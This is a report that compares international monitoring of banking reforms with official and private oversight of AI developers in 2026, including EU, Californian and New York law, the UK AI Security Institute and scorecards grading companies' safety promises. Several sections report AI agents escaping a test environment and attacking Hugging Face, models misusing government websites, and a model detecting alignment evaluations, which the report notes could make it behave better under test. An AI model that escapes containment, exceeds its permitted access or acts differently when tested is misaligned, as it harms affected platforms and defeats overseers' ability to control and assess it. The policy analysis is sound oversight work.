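### The review of the FSB's own monitoring

In 2025 the FSB began to review whether this monitoring was good enough. South Africa, which then held the G20 presidency, had asked for the review, and Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair, leads it with a small group of plenary members, according to the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* page.

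The FSB's interim report, *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), relied on existing monitoring reports. It concluded that members had generally carried out the reforms agreed soon after the 2008 crisis better than later ones. It projected that Basel III would take nearly 20 years from the start of the work to full implementation. In October 2025 the United States still had no new timetable for the last part of Basel III, after the public reaction to its 2023 proposal forced it to reconsider.

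In July 2025 the FSB issued recommendations on borrowing by investment funds and other non-banks, and it deliberately gave jurisdictions wide discretion over how to apply them. In their interim report, Quarles and his group also expect this discretion to make monitoring "particularly challenging", a problem that a reviewer of the Seoul commitments would recognise.

The interim report left changes to the monitoring for a second phase. In March 2026 the FSB (2026) said that it would look for the root causes of the slowdown in this phase, and called better monitoring a key priority. The existing programme continued meanwhile, and JD Supra's *FSB 2026 Work Programme* listed more thematic and country reviews for the year, including the one on backstop funding.

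In October 2026 the FSB published a further report from the review, announced in the Bank of Japan's *金融安定理事会による「G20金融規制改革の実施モニタリングレビュー：2026年報告書」の公表について* (2026). Any resulting changes would show only in later peer reviews. For now, anyone who wants to copy the FSB model can work from the 2017 procedure and the FSB's own finding that years of monitoring did not bring full and timely implementation.

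### More than 1,000 deviations

The best-known evidence that country reviews change rules comes from the Basel Committee. Investment Executive reported that the Committee had found more than 1,000 deviations from its standards by the time it had assessed every member once, and that members had corrected most of them during the assessments. This is roughly 50 deviations per jurisdiction, counting the EU as one. The prospect of public embarrassment may have prompted these corrections, but embarrassment itself cannot have, because members made them before the Committee published its reports.

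Members also reported on their remaining deviations. For assessments completed by the end of 2017, the Committee published overviews of what each member had done or planned by the end of 2018. ISLA's *Basel Committee Publishes Follow-Up Reports* noted that the assessed authorities wrote these overviews themselves. The overviews are useful as a list of promises to check, but they are weaker evidence that a deviation has been fixed than a second assessment would be.

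The FSB's record is more mixed. It examined derivatives trading in two thematic reviews and at least seven country reviews, including those of Hong Kong in 2018, Mexico in 2020 and Indonesia in 2021. Yet in 2025 it found that the number of members with comprehensive rules on reporting these trades had not risen in five years. The members without such rules have a small share of the market, so they may see little reason to hurry.

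Open-ended investment funds show a different problem, in which regulators largely did what they promised but with little effect on the firms. Investors in these funds can often withdraw their money faster than the fund can sell its assets. The FSB and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together securities regulators, issued recommendations on this in 2017 and 2018. IOSCO later checked 14 jurisdictions that together held more than 92% of the world's fund assets. Seven had rules fully consistent with all ten of its recommendations, and 12 had rules fully consistent with at least six. But the FSB found that the design of the funds had not changed significantly, and it issued revised recommendations in 2023.

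### The 2014 grades of the EU and the United States

On 5 December 2014 the Basel Committee published assessments of the capital rules in the two largest jurisdictions, the United States and the European Union. Both had been assessed under the programme once before, according to Central Banking's *Basel Committee*. The grades below come from the Basel Committee's summary for the United States and from A&O Shearman's *The Basel Committee assesses the EU implementation of the Basel capital framework* for the EU. "Materially non-compliant" is the old name for "partially non-compliant".

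| Grade | EU components | US components |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 8 | 7 |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 1 | 2 |
| Non-compliant | 1 | 0 |
| Overall grade | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |

The EU had slightly more components graded compliant than the United States, but its overall grade was worse because one component received the lowest possible grade. Each overall grade is one notch above the jurisdiction's worst component grade, which is the highest that today's handbook would normally allow.

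The EU's non-compliant component was counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other side of a derivative contract fails to pay. Basel III requires banks to hold capital against a fall in a derivative's value when the other side becomes less creditworthy, even if it never defaults. Regulation Tomorrow reported that the EU exempted certain derivatives from this requirement. The exemption covers many contracts with non-financial companies, pension funds and governments.

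The "materially non-compliant" component covered the rules for banks that use their own models to measure credit risk. Lincoln Daily News reported that the Committee marked Europe down for treating government debt more lightly, a sensitive point in a region that had just bailed out several countries. An EU bank could use its own models for most of its lending and still apply a zero risk weight to EU governments' debt, so it needed no capital for that debt under the risk-weighted rules.

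In the United States, the two weakest components were securitisation, in which banks turn pools of loans into securities, and the standardised approach for market risk. US regulators could not easily fix the securitisation component by themselves, because the Basel rules at that time relied partly on credit ratings and Congress had ordered federal agencies in 2010 to remove ratings from their regulations.

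Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* noted that every other jurisdiction assessed by then had been rated "compliant". The others were not necessarily more committed to Basel, because a regulator that writes its own detailed rules can amend them while the assessors are at work, as Korea's did in 2026. The EU's exemptions were in a regulation that the European Parliament and national governments had negotiated. According to The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014), the rating agency Fitch observed that removing all the major deviations would require changing that regulation.

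The EU has since revised that regulation twice and kept the derivatives exemption both times, most recently in 2024. It also kept another departure from Basel, a discount of about 24% on the capital banks need for loans to small businesses, and extended the discount to larger loans in 2019. European legislators evidently cared more about cheap credit for small firms and cheap hedging for companies than about the grade. The next assessment of the EU's risk-weighted rules will come more than 14 years after the bad grade.

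The United States also had not finalised its version of the newer Basel rules on market risk by October 2025, according to the FSB. The EU and Britain had final rules but had delayed applying them. Each delay gives the other jurisdictions a reason to wait, because banks complain when foreign competitors face lighter requirements.

*Basel Committee at 50*, from the Indian economic research institute NCAER, also attributes resistance to national interests, which returned as memories of the crisis faded, and to banks that saw the standards as a burden. Some jurisdictions considered the assessments too mechanical, and the assessors gave that criticism some support by finding several ambiguities in the Basel text itself.

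### Did the grades cause the corrections?

The count of more than 1,000 deviations is not enough to answer this. Members were still writing and revising their Basel III rules during the first round, so they might have made many of the changes anyway. An assessor's finding may also prompt a change without a grade, since a regulator who learns that a definition is missing can add it. And the count gives a missing definition the same weight as an exemption for a whole class of derivatives, so a country could correct 49 of 50 deviations and leave the only important one.

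The count of corrections can also understate the programme's effect, because a regulator who expects assessors in two years may follow the Basel text closely from the start and leave them nothing to correct. This early compliance could be the programme's most valuable result.

Researchers could use the assessment timetable to better judge whether assessments lead members to correct their deviations. They would choose a standard that all members had to adopt, record each member's deviations before any assessment, and compare members assessed early with those still waiting. If the early group corrected more over the same months, the assessments probably had an effect. To separate the effect of the grade from that of the findings, researchers would also need to compare graded reviews with reviews that list deviations but give no grade.

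Even this would leave doubts, because there are only about 20 jurisdictions and the Committee does not choose their order at random. It delays assessing some countries because they have no final rule, and those countries may differ from the rest in other ways. The published evidence consists largely of the Committee's own counts and members' self-reports.

Assessments seem to work well on gaps that the assessed authority did not intend and can close by itself. They have done much less against deviations that politicians chose, even when the bad grade drew press coverage around the world.

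### Supervisors who examine one bank at a time

National supervisors, rather than any of these reviews, examine named banks. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, may examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. It keeps teams of resident examiners at the largest banks year-round. They read internal reports, meet managers and can follow a problem from month to month. Outside evaluators of AI models have been compared to resident examiners, but the examiners have access by law, not by agreement with the bank.

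A team of ECB staff and officials from the national authorities supervises each large bank in the euro area. If the team finds a problem, the ECB can require the bank to hold more capital, restrict its business or, in the worst case, withdraw its licence.

Bank supervisors also give grades, but in the United States they keep them secret. They rate each bank from 1 to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and the bank may not disclose the result. Publishing a bad rating could lead depositors to withdraw their money and cause the failure that supervisors wanted to prevent. A country with a poor Basel grade faces no such danger. But because bank ratings are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the examiners did their job until a bank fails.

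Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve's own review that April reported that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. Examiners had seen many of the weaknesses, but their superiors did not force the bank to fix them quickly enough. Bowman's *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on supervisory modernization* (2026) shows that the Federal Reserve was still working on the lessons more than three years later. Resident examiners with full access and legal powers are therefore not enough unless someone acts on what they find.

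### Banks that operate in several countries

A large bank may have its headquarters in one country and subsidiaries in 30 others, so no single supervisor sees all of it. The supervisors meet in a college, which the authority from the bank's home country normally chairs. They share information, compare their views of the bank's risks and plan joint work. Outside the EU, a college usually cannot bind its members, and each supervisor uses its own powers at home. Within the EU, supervisors make some decisions jointly, including those on extra capital.

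The FSB said that by 2017 every member hosting a systemically important institution had reported setting up colleges and assessing risks in them. These are again members' own reports. They show that colleges exist, but not whether a home supervisor tells the others about a problem early enough for them to act.

Authorities also examine whether they could close or restructure the largest banks without a taxpayer rescue. The FSB and the Basel Committee list 29 or 30 global systemically important banks each year. Each bank's home authority convenes a crisis management group with the main foreign authorities, and the group assesses the obstacles to an orderly failure. The FSB then publishes a summary of the results across banks. A&O Shearman's *FSB 2025 resolution report* describes the most recent summary.

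US regulators have gone further by publishing results for named banks. Large US banks must write plans for how they would fail in an orderly way. In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation announced that the plans of five banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, were not credible, and gave them until October to fix the faults. Four did, but Wells Fargo fixed only one of its three deficiencies, and in December the regulators barred it from setting up international banking entities or acquiring non-bank subsidiaries. They lifted the restrictions in April 2017, after it submitted an acceptable plan.

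This is closer to a review of AI safety frameworks than anything the Basel Committee does with countries. Each bank wrote its own document about a severe event that had not happened. The regulators judged the document against published criteria, named the banks that fell short and set a deadline. But they could restrict a bank's business, and without that power Wells Fargo would have had less reason to revise its document.

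### Same portfolio, different risk weights

In 2013 the Basel Committee used RCAP's thematic assessments to find out how much banks' measurements of the same risks differ. Large banks may use their own models if a supervisor approves them, and investors had begun to doubt the results.

For its January 2013 study of market risk, the Committee gave 15 banks the same imaginary trading portfolios and asked each how much capital its models would require. For the most diversified portfolio, the results ranged from about €13 million to about €34 million. They differed partly because banks had made different modelling choices and partly because some supervisors had imposed stricter multipliers or limits than others.

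The July 2013 study covered ordinary credit risk. The Committee first compared average risk weights across banks and attributed most of the variation to differences in what the banks owned, which is what a risk-based rule should produce. It then asked 32 international banking groups for their risk estimates for governments, banks and companies that several of them had lent to. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed on how likely a given borrower was to default and how much they would lose if it did.

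For some outliers, these differences could move a capital ratio of 10% by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction, although most banks were in a narrower range. Suppose a bank has €10 billion of capital and, on typical estimates, €100 billion of risk-weighted assets:

- A cautious bank that calculates €125 billion for the same loans reports a ratio of 10 ÷ 125 = 8%.
- A lenient bank that calculates about €83 billion reports 10 ÷ 83 = 12%.

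The second bank looks 50% stronger than the first, even though both have the same capital and the same loans. This could happen without the second bank breaking any rule. Governments and large companies rarely default, so banks have little data on them, and careful modellers can reach different estimates of the risk. A bank also has an incentive to choose the lower estimate, because it then needs less capital. None of this would affect the country's Basel grade.

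The Committee found the spread by having every bank measure the same thing. Comparing rulebooks could not have revealed it. The Committee published the results without naming the banks, so investors learned that reported ratios were unreliable but not which banks' ratios were. The output floor, which the Committee added in 2017, does not determine which bank's estimate is right, so a supervisor still has to examine the model and the loan records inside the bank.

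## Which official bodies can examine an AI developer today

An official assessor here means a public body with a mandate to judge whether a named company keeps its commitments. By December 2026, AI developers had such assessors in the EU and California, where legislators had turned some of the promises companies signed at Seoul in May 2024 into legal duties. The usual claim that AI developers have no official assessor was close to the truth at the time of the signing, but was out of date in those two places by December 2026.

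### The EU can demand the model itself

The European Commission has the strongest powers, which come from the EU's AI Act of 2024. Its AI Office supervises every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. These companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

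The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the four articles that contain the Commission's main powers.

| Article | What the Commission may do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it, including its source code |
| 93 | Require a company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
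| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission can evaluate a company's model under article 92 of the EU AI Act when the documents do not settle whether the company complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts to do this. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A company can also be fined for refusing access or giving misleading answers, so these powers are much closer to a bank supervisor's than to a Basel assessment team's.

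The AI Office comes closer still to judging commitments through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet the Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of systemic-risk models undertake to write a safety framework, to send the AI Office a report on each model before releasing it in the EU, and in most cases to bring in external evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance in another way.

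The Act lets the AI Office monitor whether signatories adhere to the code. The AI Office therefore meets the definition of an official assessor for the code, since it is a public body that can check a named company against a text the company chose to sign. Much of the code's safety chapter covers the same ground as the Seoul commitments, but the AI Office has no mandate to enforce the Seoul text itself. A company that broke a promise found only in the Seoul text would not breach EU law.

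According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their heavier duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative before August and read the requests as a sign that the office now expected companies to be ready. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

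In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 11 September, a European Commission spokesman responded to a question about incidents with OpenAI's agents by saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents. So far, the Commission is known only to have asked questions and issued warnings, so there is little evidence of how it would handle a company that refused to cooperate.

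The EU AI Office's capacity is also uncertain. Its unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Basel Committee graded six countries' leverage rules with a team of five, but that team was reading published regulations, whereas testing one frontier model for one kind of danger can occupy a specialist team for weeks. The leading developers release several models a year. The office also depends on companies to tell it when something goes wrong. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, 高 reported.

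The EU AI Act protects the business secrets that companies hand over and does not require the AI Office to publish its evaluation of a model. A company could therefore pass or fail an examination without its customers, or a reviewer of its Seoul commitments, finding out. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### In California, a framework becomes binding

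California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first US law to regulate developers of frontier models, according to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI With New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The main duties apply to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that reaches the same capability with less computation can fall outside the law, even if its model is dangerous.

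A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outsiders took part in them. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

The duty to follow the framework matters most for anyone reviewing promises. At Seoul, companies promised to publish a framework and be guided by it. California law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and prohibits them from making materially false statements about their compliance. The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, and so has a mandate to act on the hardest of the three questions in a review, whether a company follows its policy.

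But nobody in the state government judges whether the policy is strict enough. A company may also weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Its lawyers have some reason to recommend replacing a precise threshold with a statement that the company will use its judgement, because the threshold is easier to enforce in court. A $1 million penalty is only 0.2% of the revenue at which the main duties begin, although a serious failure could involve several violations.

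Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but the law does not create examiners who visit companies. From 2027, the office must also publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies. The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, though a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count separately. Companies may therefore never have to report an attack by AI agents under this law if it damages only computers. Hirst and Hossain noted that the Attorney General planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", who would at least help the state understand the reports.

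### New York gives the job to its bank supervisor

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its duties largely follow California's, but large developers have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The Act also provides for an oversight office to assess large developers and publish annual reports. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers and so already knows how to examine companies that are reluctant to disclose their problems.

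As of December 2026, this office had no track record. It could become the first standing official assessor of AI developers in the United States if its reports examine companies individually and by name. If it publishes only industry-wide findings, outsiders will learn about as much as they do from the Basel Committee's anonymous comparisons of banks' risk models. Congress could also override both states' laws. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a comprehensive AI bill was before Congress in November, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

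### Governments that test models by agreement

The US federal government sees models before release, although no law requires companies to provide them. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly states that it does not create any licensing requirement.

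Events that month cast doubt on the word "voluntary". On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

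Such a system can stop a release, but the government has no stated mandate to check whether a company has kept its promises. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without published criteria, an outsider cannot tell whether a model was delayed because it failed a safety test or because its developer was in a dispute with the government.

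In September the White House unveiled another executive order and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The administration's tone changed within two weeks. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government websites, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force announced that all companies must immediately report and remedy such incidents (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). A reporting mandate gives the government more information but does not by itself make anyone responsible for judging each company's safety framework.

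The UK's AI Security Institute has less power but a longer public record. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no statutory right of access to companies' models, so it relies on developers to grant it. Its staff test whether models could help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, and how easily users can get round the safeguards.

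The Institute publishes some results for named models. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart reported on joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In December 2026, the Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. This is a problem for any assessor who relies on tests, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

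The Institute tests models and can report that a safeguard failed, but it does not decide whether releasing the model broke the developer's safety framework. It also has reason to be careful about what it publishes, because a developer that dislikes a report could stop cooperating. Private evaluators that get access by contract have the same problem.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

Other authorities get involved only when they suspect that harm or deception has already occurred. They can compel a specific company to provide evidence, but they rely mainly on general laws that long predate large AI models.

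The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of September 2026, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). On 14 October it sent each company a civil investigative demand (a kind of subpoena) of more than 50 pages. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had also received such demands, Curi reported.

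The inquiry rests on the ban on unfair or deceptive practices in section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. The agency therefore wants both a company's advertising and its incident records, so that it can compare what the company told customers with what it did. Section 5 alone does not require a company to have a safety framework or to honour one. The FTC can end an inquiry with a lawsuit, a settlement or no action, and it need not report how well each company performed. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, so the inquiry is less separate from the administration's AI policy than a reviewer would want.

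California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack on Hugging Face that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of coordinated AI agents. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, missed signs that agents had already escaped, broke its internal policies, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state still has to prove these allegations in court.

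The complaint's title page cites two general statutes. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and it covers what OpenAI told people about its safeguards. Prosecutors can also use it to enforce other statutes, because breaching one can count as an unlawful practice. The second statute lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which in this case means conduct that endangers the public at large. It lets the state argue that the testing was dangerous whatever OpenAI said about it.

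California has sued OpenAI and wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the Hugging Face hack.

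The months before the lawsuit show how slowly an outside authority can get information. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But according to the office, the company refused to give detailed information about all these incidents, and sent mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state's account is right, investigators got a count of the incidents through the subpoena, but not the records they needed to understand them. A resident bank examiner would normally have access to such records before a crisis.

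Bonta also had an unusual agreement with OpenAI. State attorneys general oversee charitable assets, and a non-profit controlled OpenAI when it reorganised in 2025. The California Attorney General's Office announced OpenAI's concessions, including a promise to prioritise safety, in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The agreement was binding and required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a Politico report in the newsletter Shopifreaks. Bonta could therefore enforce safety promises that OpenAI had made directly to him, but he could not obtain the same agreement from most of its competitors, because they had no charitable assets to reorganise.

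Other states are also pressing OpenAI. Fifteen demanded transparency about the Hugging Face attack, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. Boone reported that at least eight had already sued over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, including harm to children. These cases concern a released product, so a verdict would reveal little about how OpenAI tests unreleased models.

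### Self-reports at the OECD and a proposal at the UN

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, runs the main international system for reporting on voluntary AI commitments. In October 2023 the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, named the Hiroshima code after that year's summit. Its 11 actions include testing models, reporting incidents and protecting model weights. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for companies to describe how they apply the code.

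A company answers a questionnaire covering seven areas, from how it identifies risks to how it labels AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers under the company's name. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Participation is voluntary, and the OECD does not verify or grade the answers.

The shared questions still help because a reviewer can compare two companies' answers without searching through differently structured documents. A specific answer also gives investigators or journalists something to test later. But the OECD only collects the self-assessments, whereas in the Basel process an assessor then reads them. A careful description of good intentions can also look better than a frank account of a failed test.

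On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The UN's existing international scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, summarises evidence and has no mandate to examine companies.

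If countries agree on such a framework, an overseer could use much of the Basel method to check each country's AI rules. It would still need national authorities with enough power and staff to examine the developers, and the Paris Call does not name those authorities either.

### Only one of four functions has no official body

The EU's AI Office can assess an individual company against the AI Act and monitor whether it adheres to the code of practice it signed. California's Attorney General can sue a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. However, no official body regularly grades each company on its voluntary commitments and publishes the results.

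| Function | Who does it in December 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The UK AI Security Institute and the US government, by agreement; the AI Office can demand access | Officials publish only some results, and a test does not establish whether a company kept its promises |
| Enforcing a law | The European Commission and California's Attorney General; the FTC under consumer law; New York from January 2027 | A promise counts only where a law covers it |
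| Collecting self-reports | The OECD, in public; the AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services, largely in confidence | The OECD does not verify the answers |
| Grading a company on its voluntary commitments | No official body | Only outsiders without official powers publish grades |

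## Turning a company's promises into criteria and a grade

Outsiders without official powers have partly filled the gap by using scorecards to grade companies, mostly from public documents. They have to turn loosely worded promises into questions with clear answers, and how they do this can greatly change a company's grade.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions about the White House promises

The fullest attempt is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They scored the 15 companies that signed the eight White House commitments in 2023, along with Apple, which signed in July 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, worded from the text of the commitments, and gave each of the 16 companies a 1 or a 0 on each indicator. They split the promise to protect unreleased model weights, for example, into three indicators: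 whether the company describes how it secures the weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it.

A company earned a point only if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator required. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company then controlled its own score. Two of them independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, with a source and a quotation for each, and the whole group settled disagreements.

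The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of them scoring zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which cannot be right. The other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, so all 16 together earned at most 10 of 48 possible points, or 21%.) Companies averaged 34% on encouraging outsiders to report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

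Some of these scores reflect the scoring method more than the companies' conduct. The commitment on labelling AI-generated sound and images had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that make no such content passed automatically. Among the eight that do make it, the average was 84%. The overall score counts every indicator equally, and public reporting has seven indicators while weight security has only three, so a company could score 90% overall even if it left its model weights unguarded.

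The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the pairs. Two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time, because about half the answers were positive. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments, such as the one on "advancing privacy". Their rule was to credit a step towards a commitment even if the company's other conduct contradicted that commitment. For example, they gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

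### Who has published a safety framework

The Seoul commitments gave graders an easier starting point because the companies had promised to publish a safety framework by the February 2025 summit in France. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, reported days after the deadline that ten of the 16 original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The group found every company's risk thresholds vague, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

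The latest full count is in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. By December 2025, 20 companies had signed and 12 of them had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai.

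### The AI Safety Index

For the fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on safety in general. The Institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five answered. The experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged their grades within each of six domains, then averaged the domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

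| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | Signed, framework published |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | Signed, framework published |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | Signed, framework published |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | Signed, framework published |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | Signed, no framework |
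| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | Not signed |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | Signed, framework published |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | Not signed |
| Mistral AI | F (0.33) | F | F | Signed, no framework |

"Existential safety" covers a company's preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities and escape control. The Institute gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text. The C fits the other grades better because the table always rounds down. For example, Anthropic's 2.66 is closer to a B- (2.7) but counts as a C+.

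The Index is a poor measure of whether companies keep their promises. Only one of its 37 indicators directly records what a company did about the Seoul commitments. Two others record whether the company answered the Institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, so a company could keep every promise and still lose marks. Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments but published no framework, received the same D- for safety frameworks as Alibaba, which never promised one.

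### Silence can mean two things

When graders find no public evidence that a company did something, the company may have done nothing or may not have disclosed what it did. Wang and colleagues gave a zero in both cases. Only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company with excellent security for its model weights could score zero on security without breaking its commitments.

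Companies have some good reasons to withhold information. A detailed account of how a company protects its weights could help a thief, and a company may need a government's permission to disclose information the two have shared. The Seoul text also allows companies to keep sensitive information from the public. But at least one company had published enough to earn a point on each of the three weight-security indicators, so the others could probably disclose as much with little danger.

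The Future of Life Institute used its survey to try to reduce the problem, but it still had to assume that companies' official reports were true, which it considers a significant limitation. For example, the Index lists Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented because Anthropic said so in its survey answers.

A reviewer can at least separate promises to publish from promises to act. If a company promised to publish a framework and nobody can find one, it has broken the promise, even if it has an unpublished framework. Mistral may have one, because it agreed to write one when it signed the EU's code of practice, but at Seoul it promised to publish it. If a company promised to test its models and has published no results, the reviewer should record the promise as "not verified", separately from promises the company demonstrably broke.

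### Splitting one promise into five parts

Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, in AGORA's copy, covers what a company will do when a model becomes too dangerous. A reviewer could split its promises, which concern both documents and conduct, into five parts.

| Part | What the company promised | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
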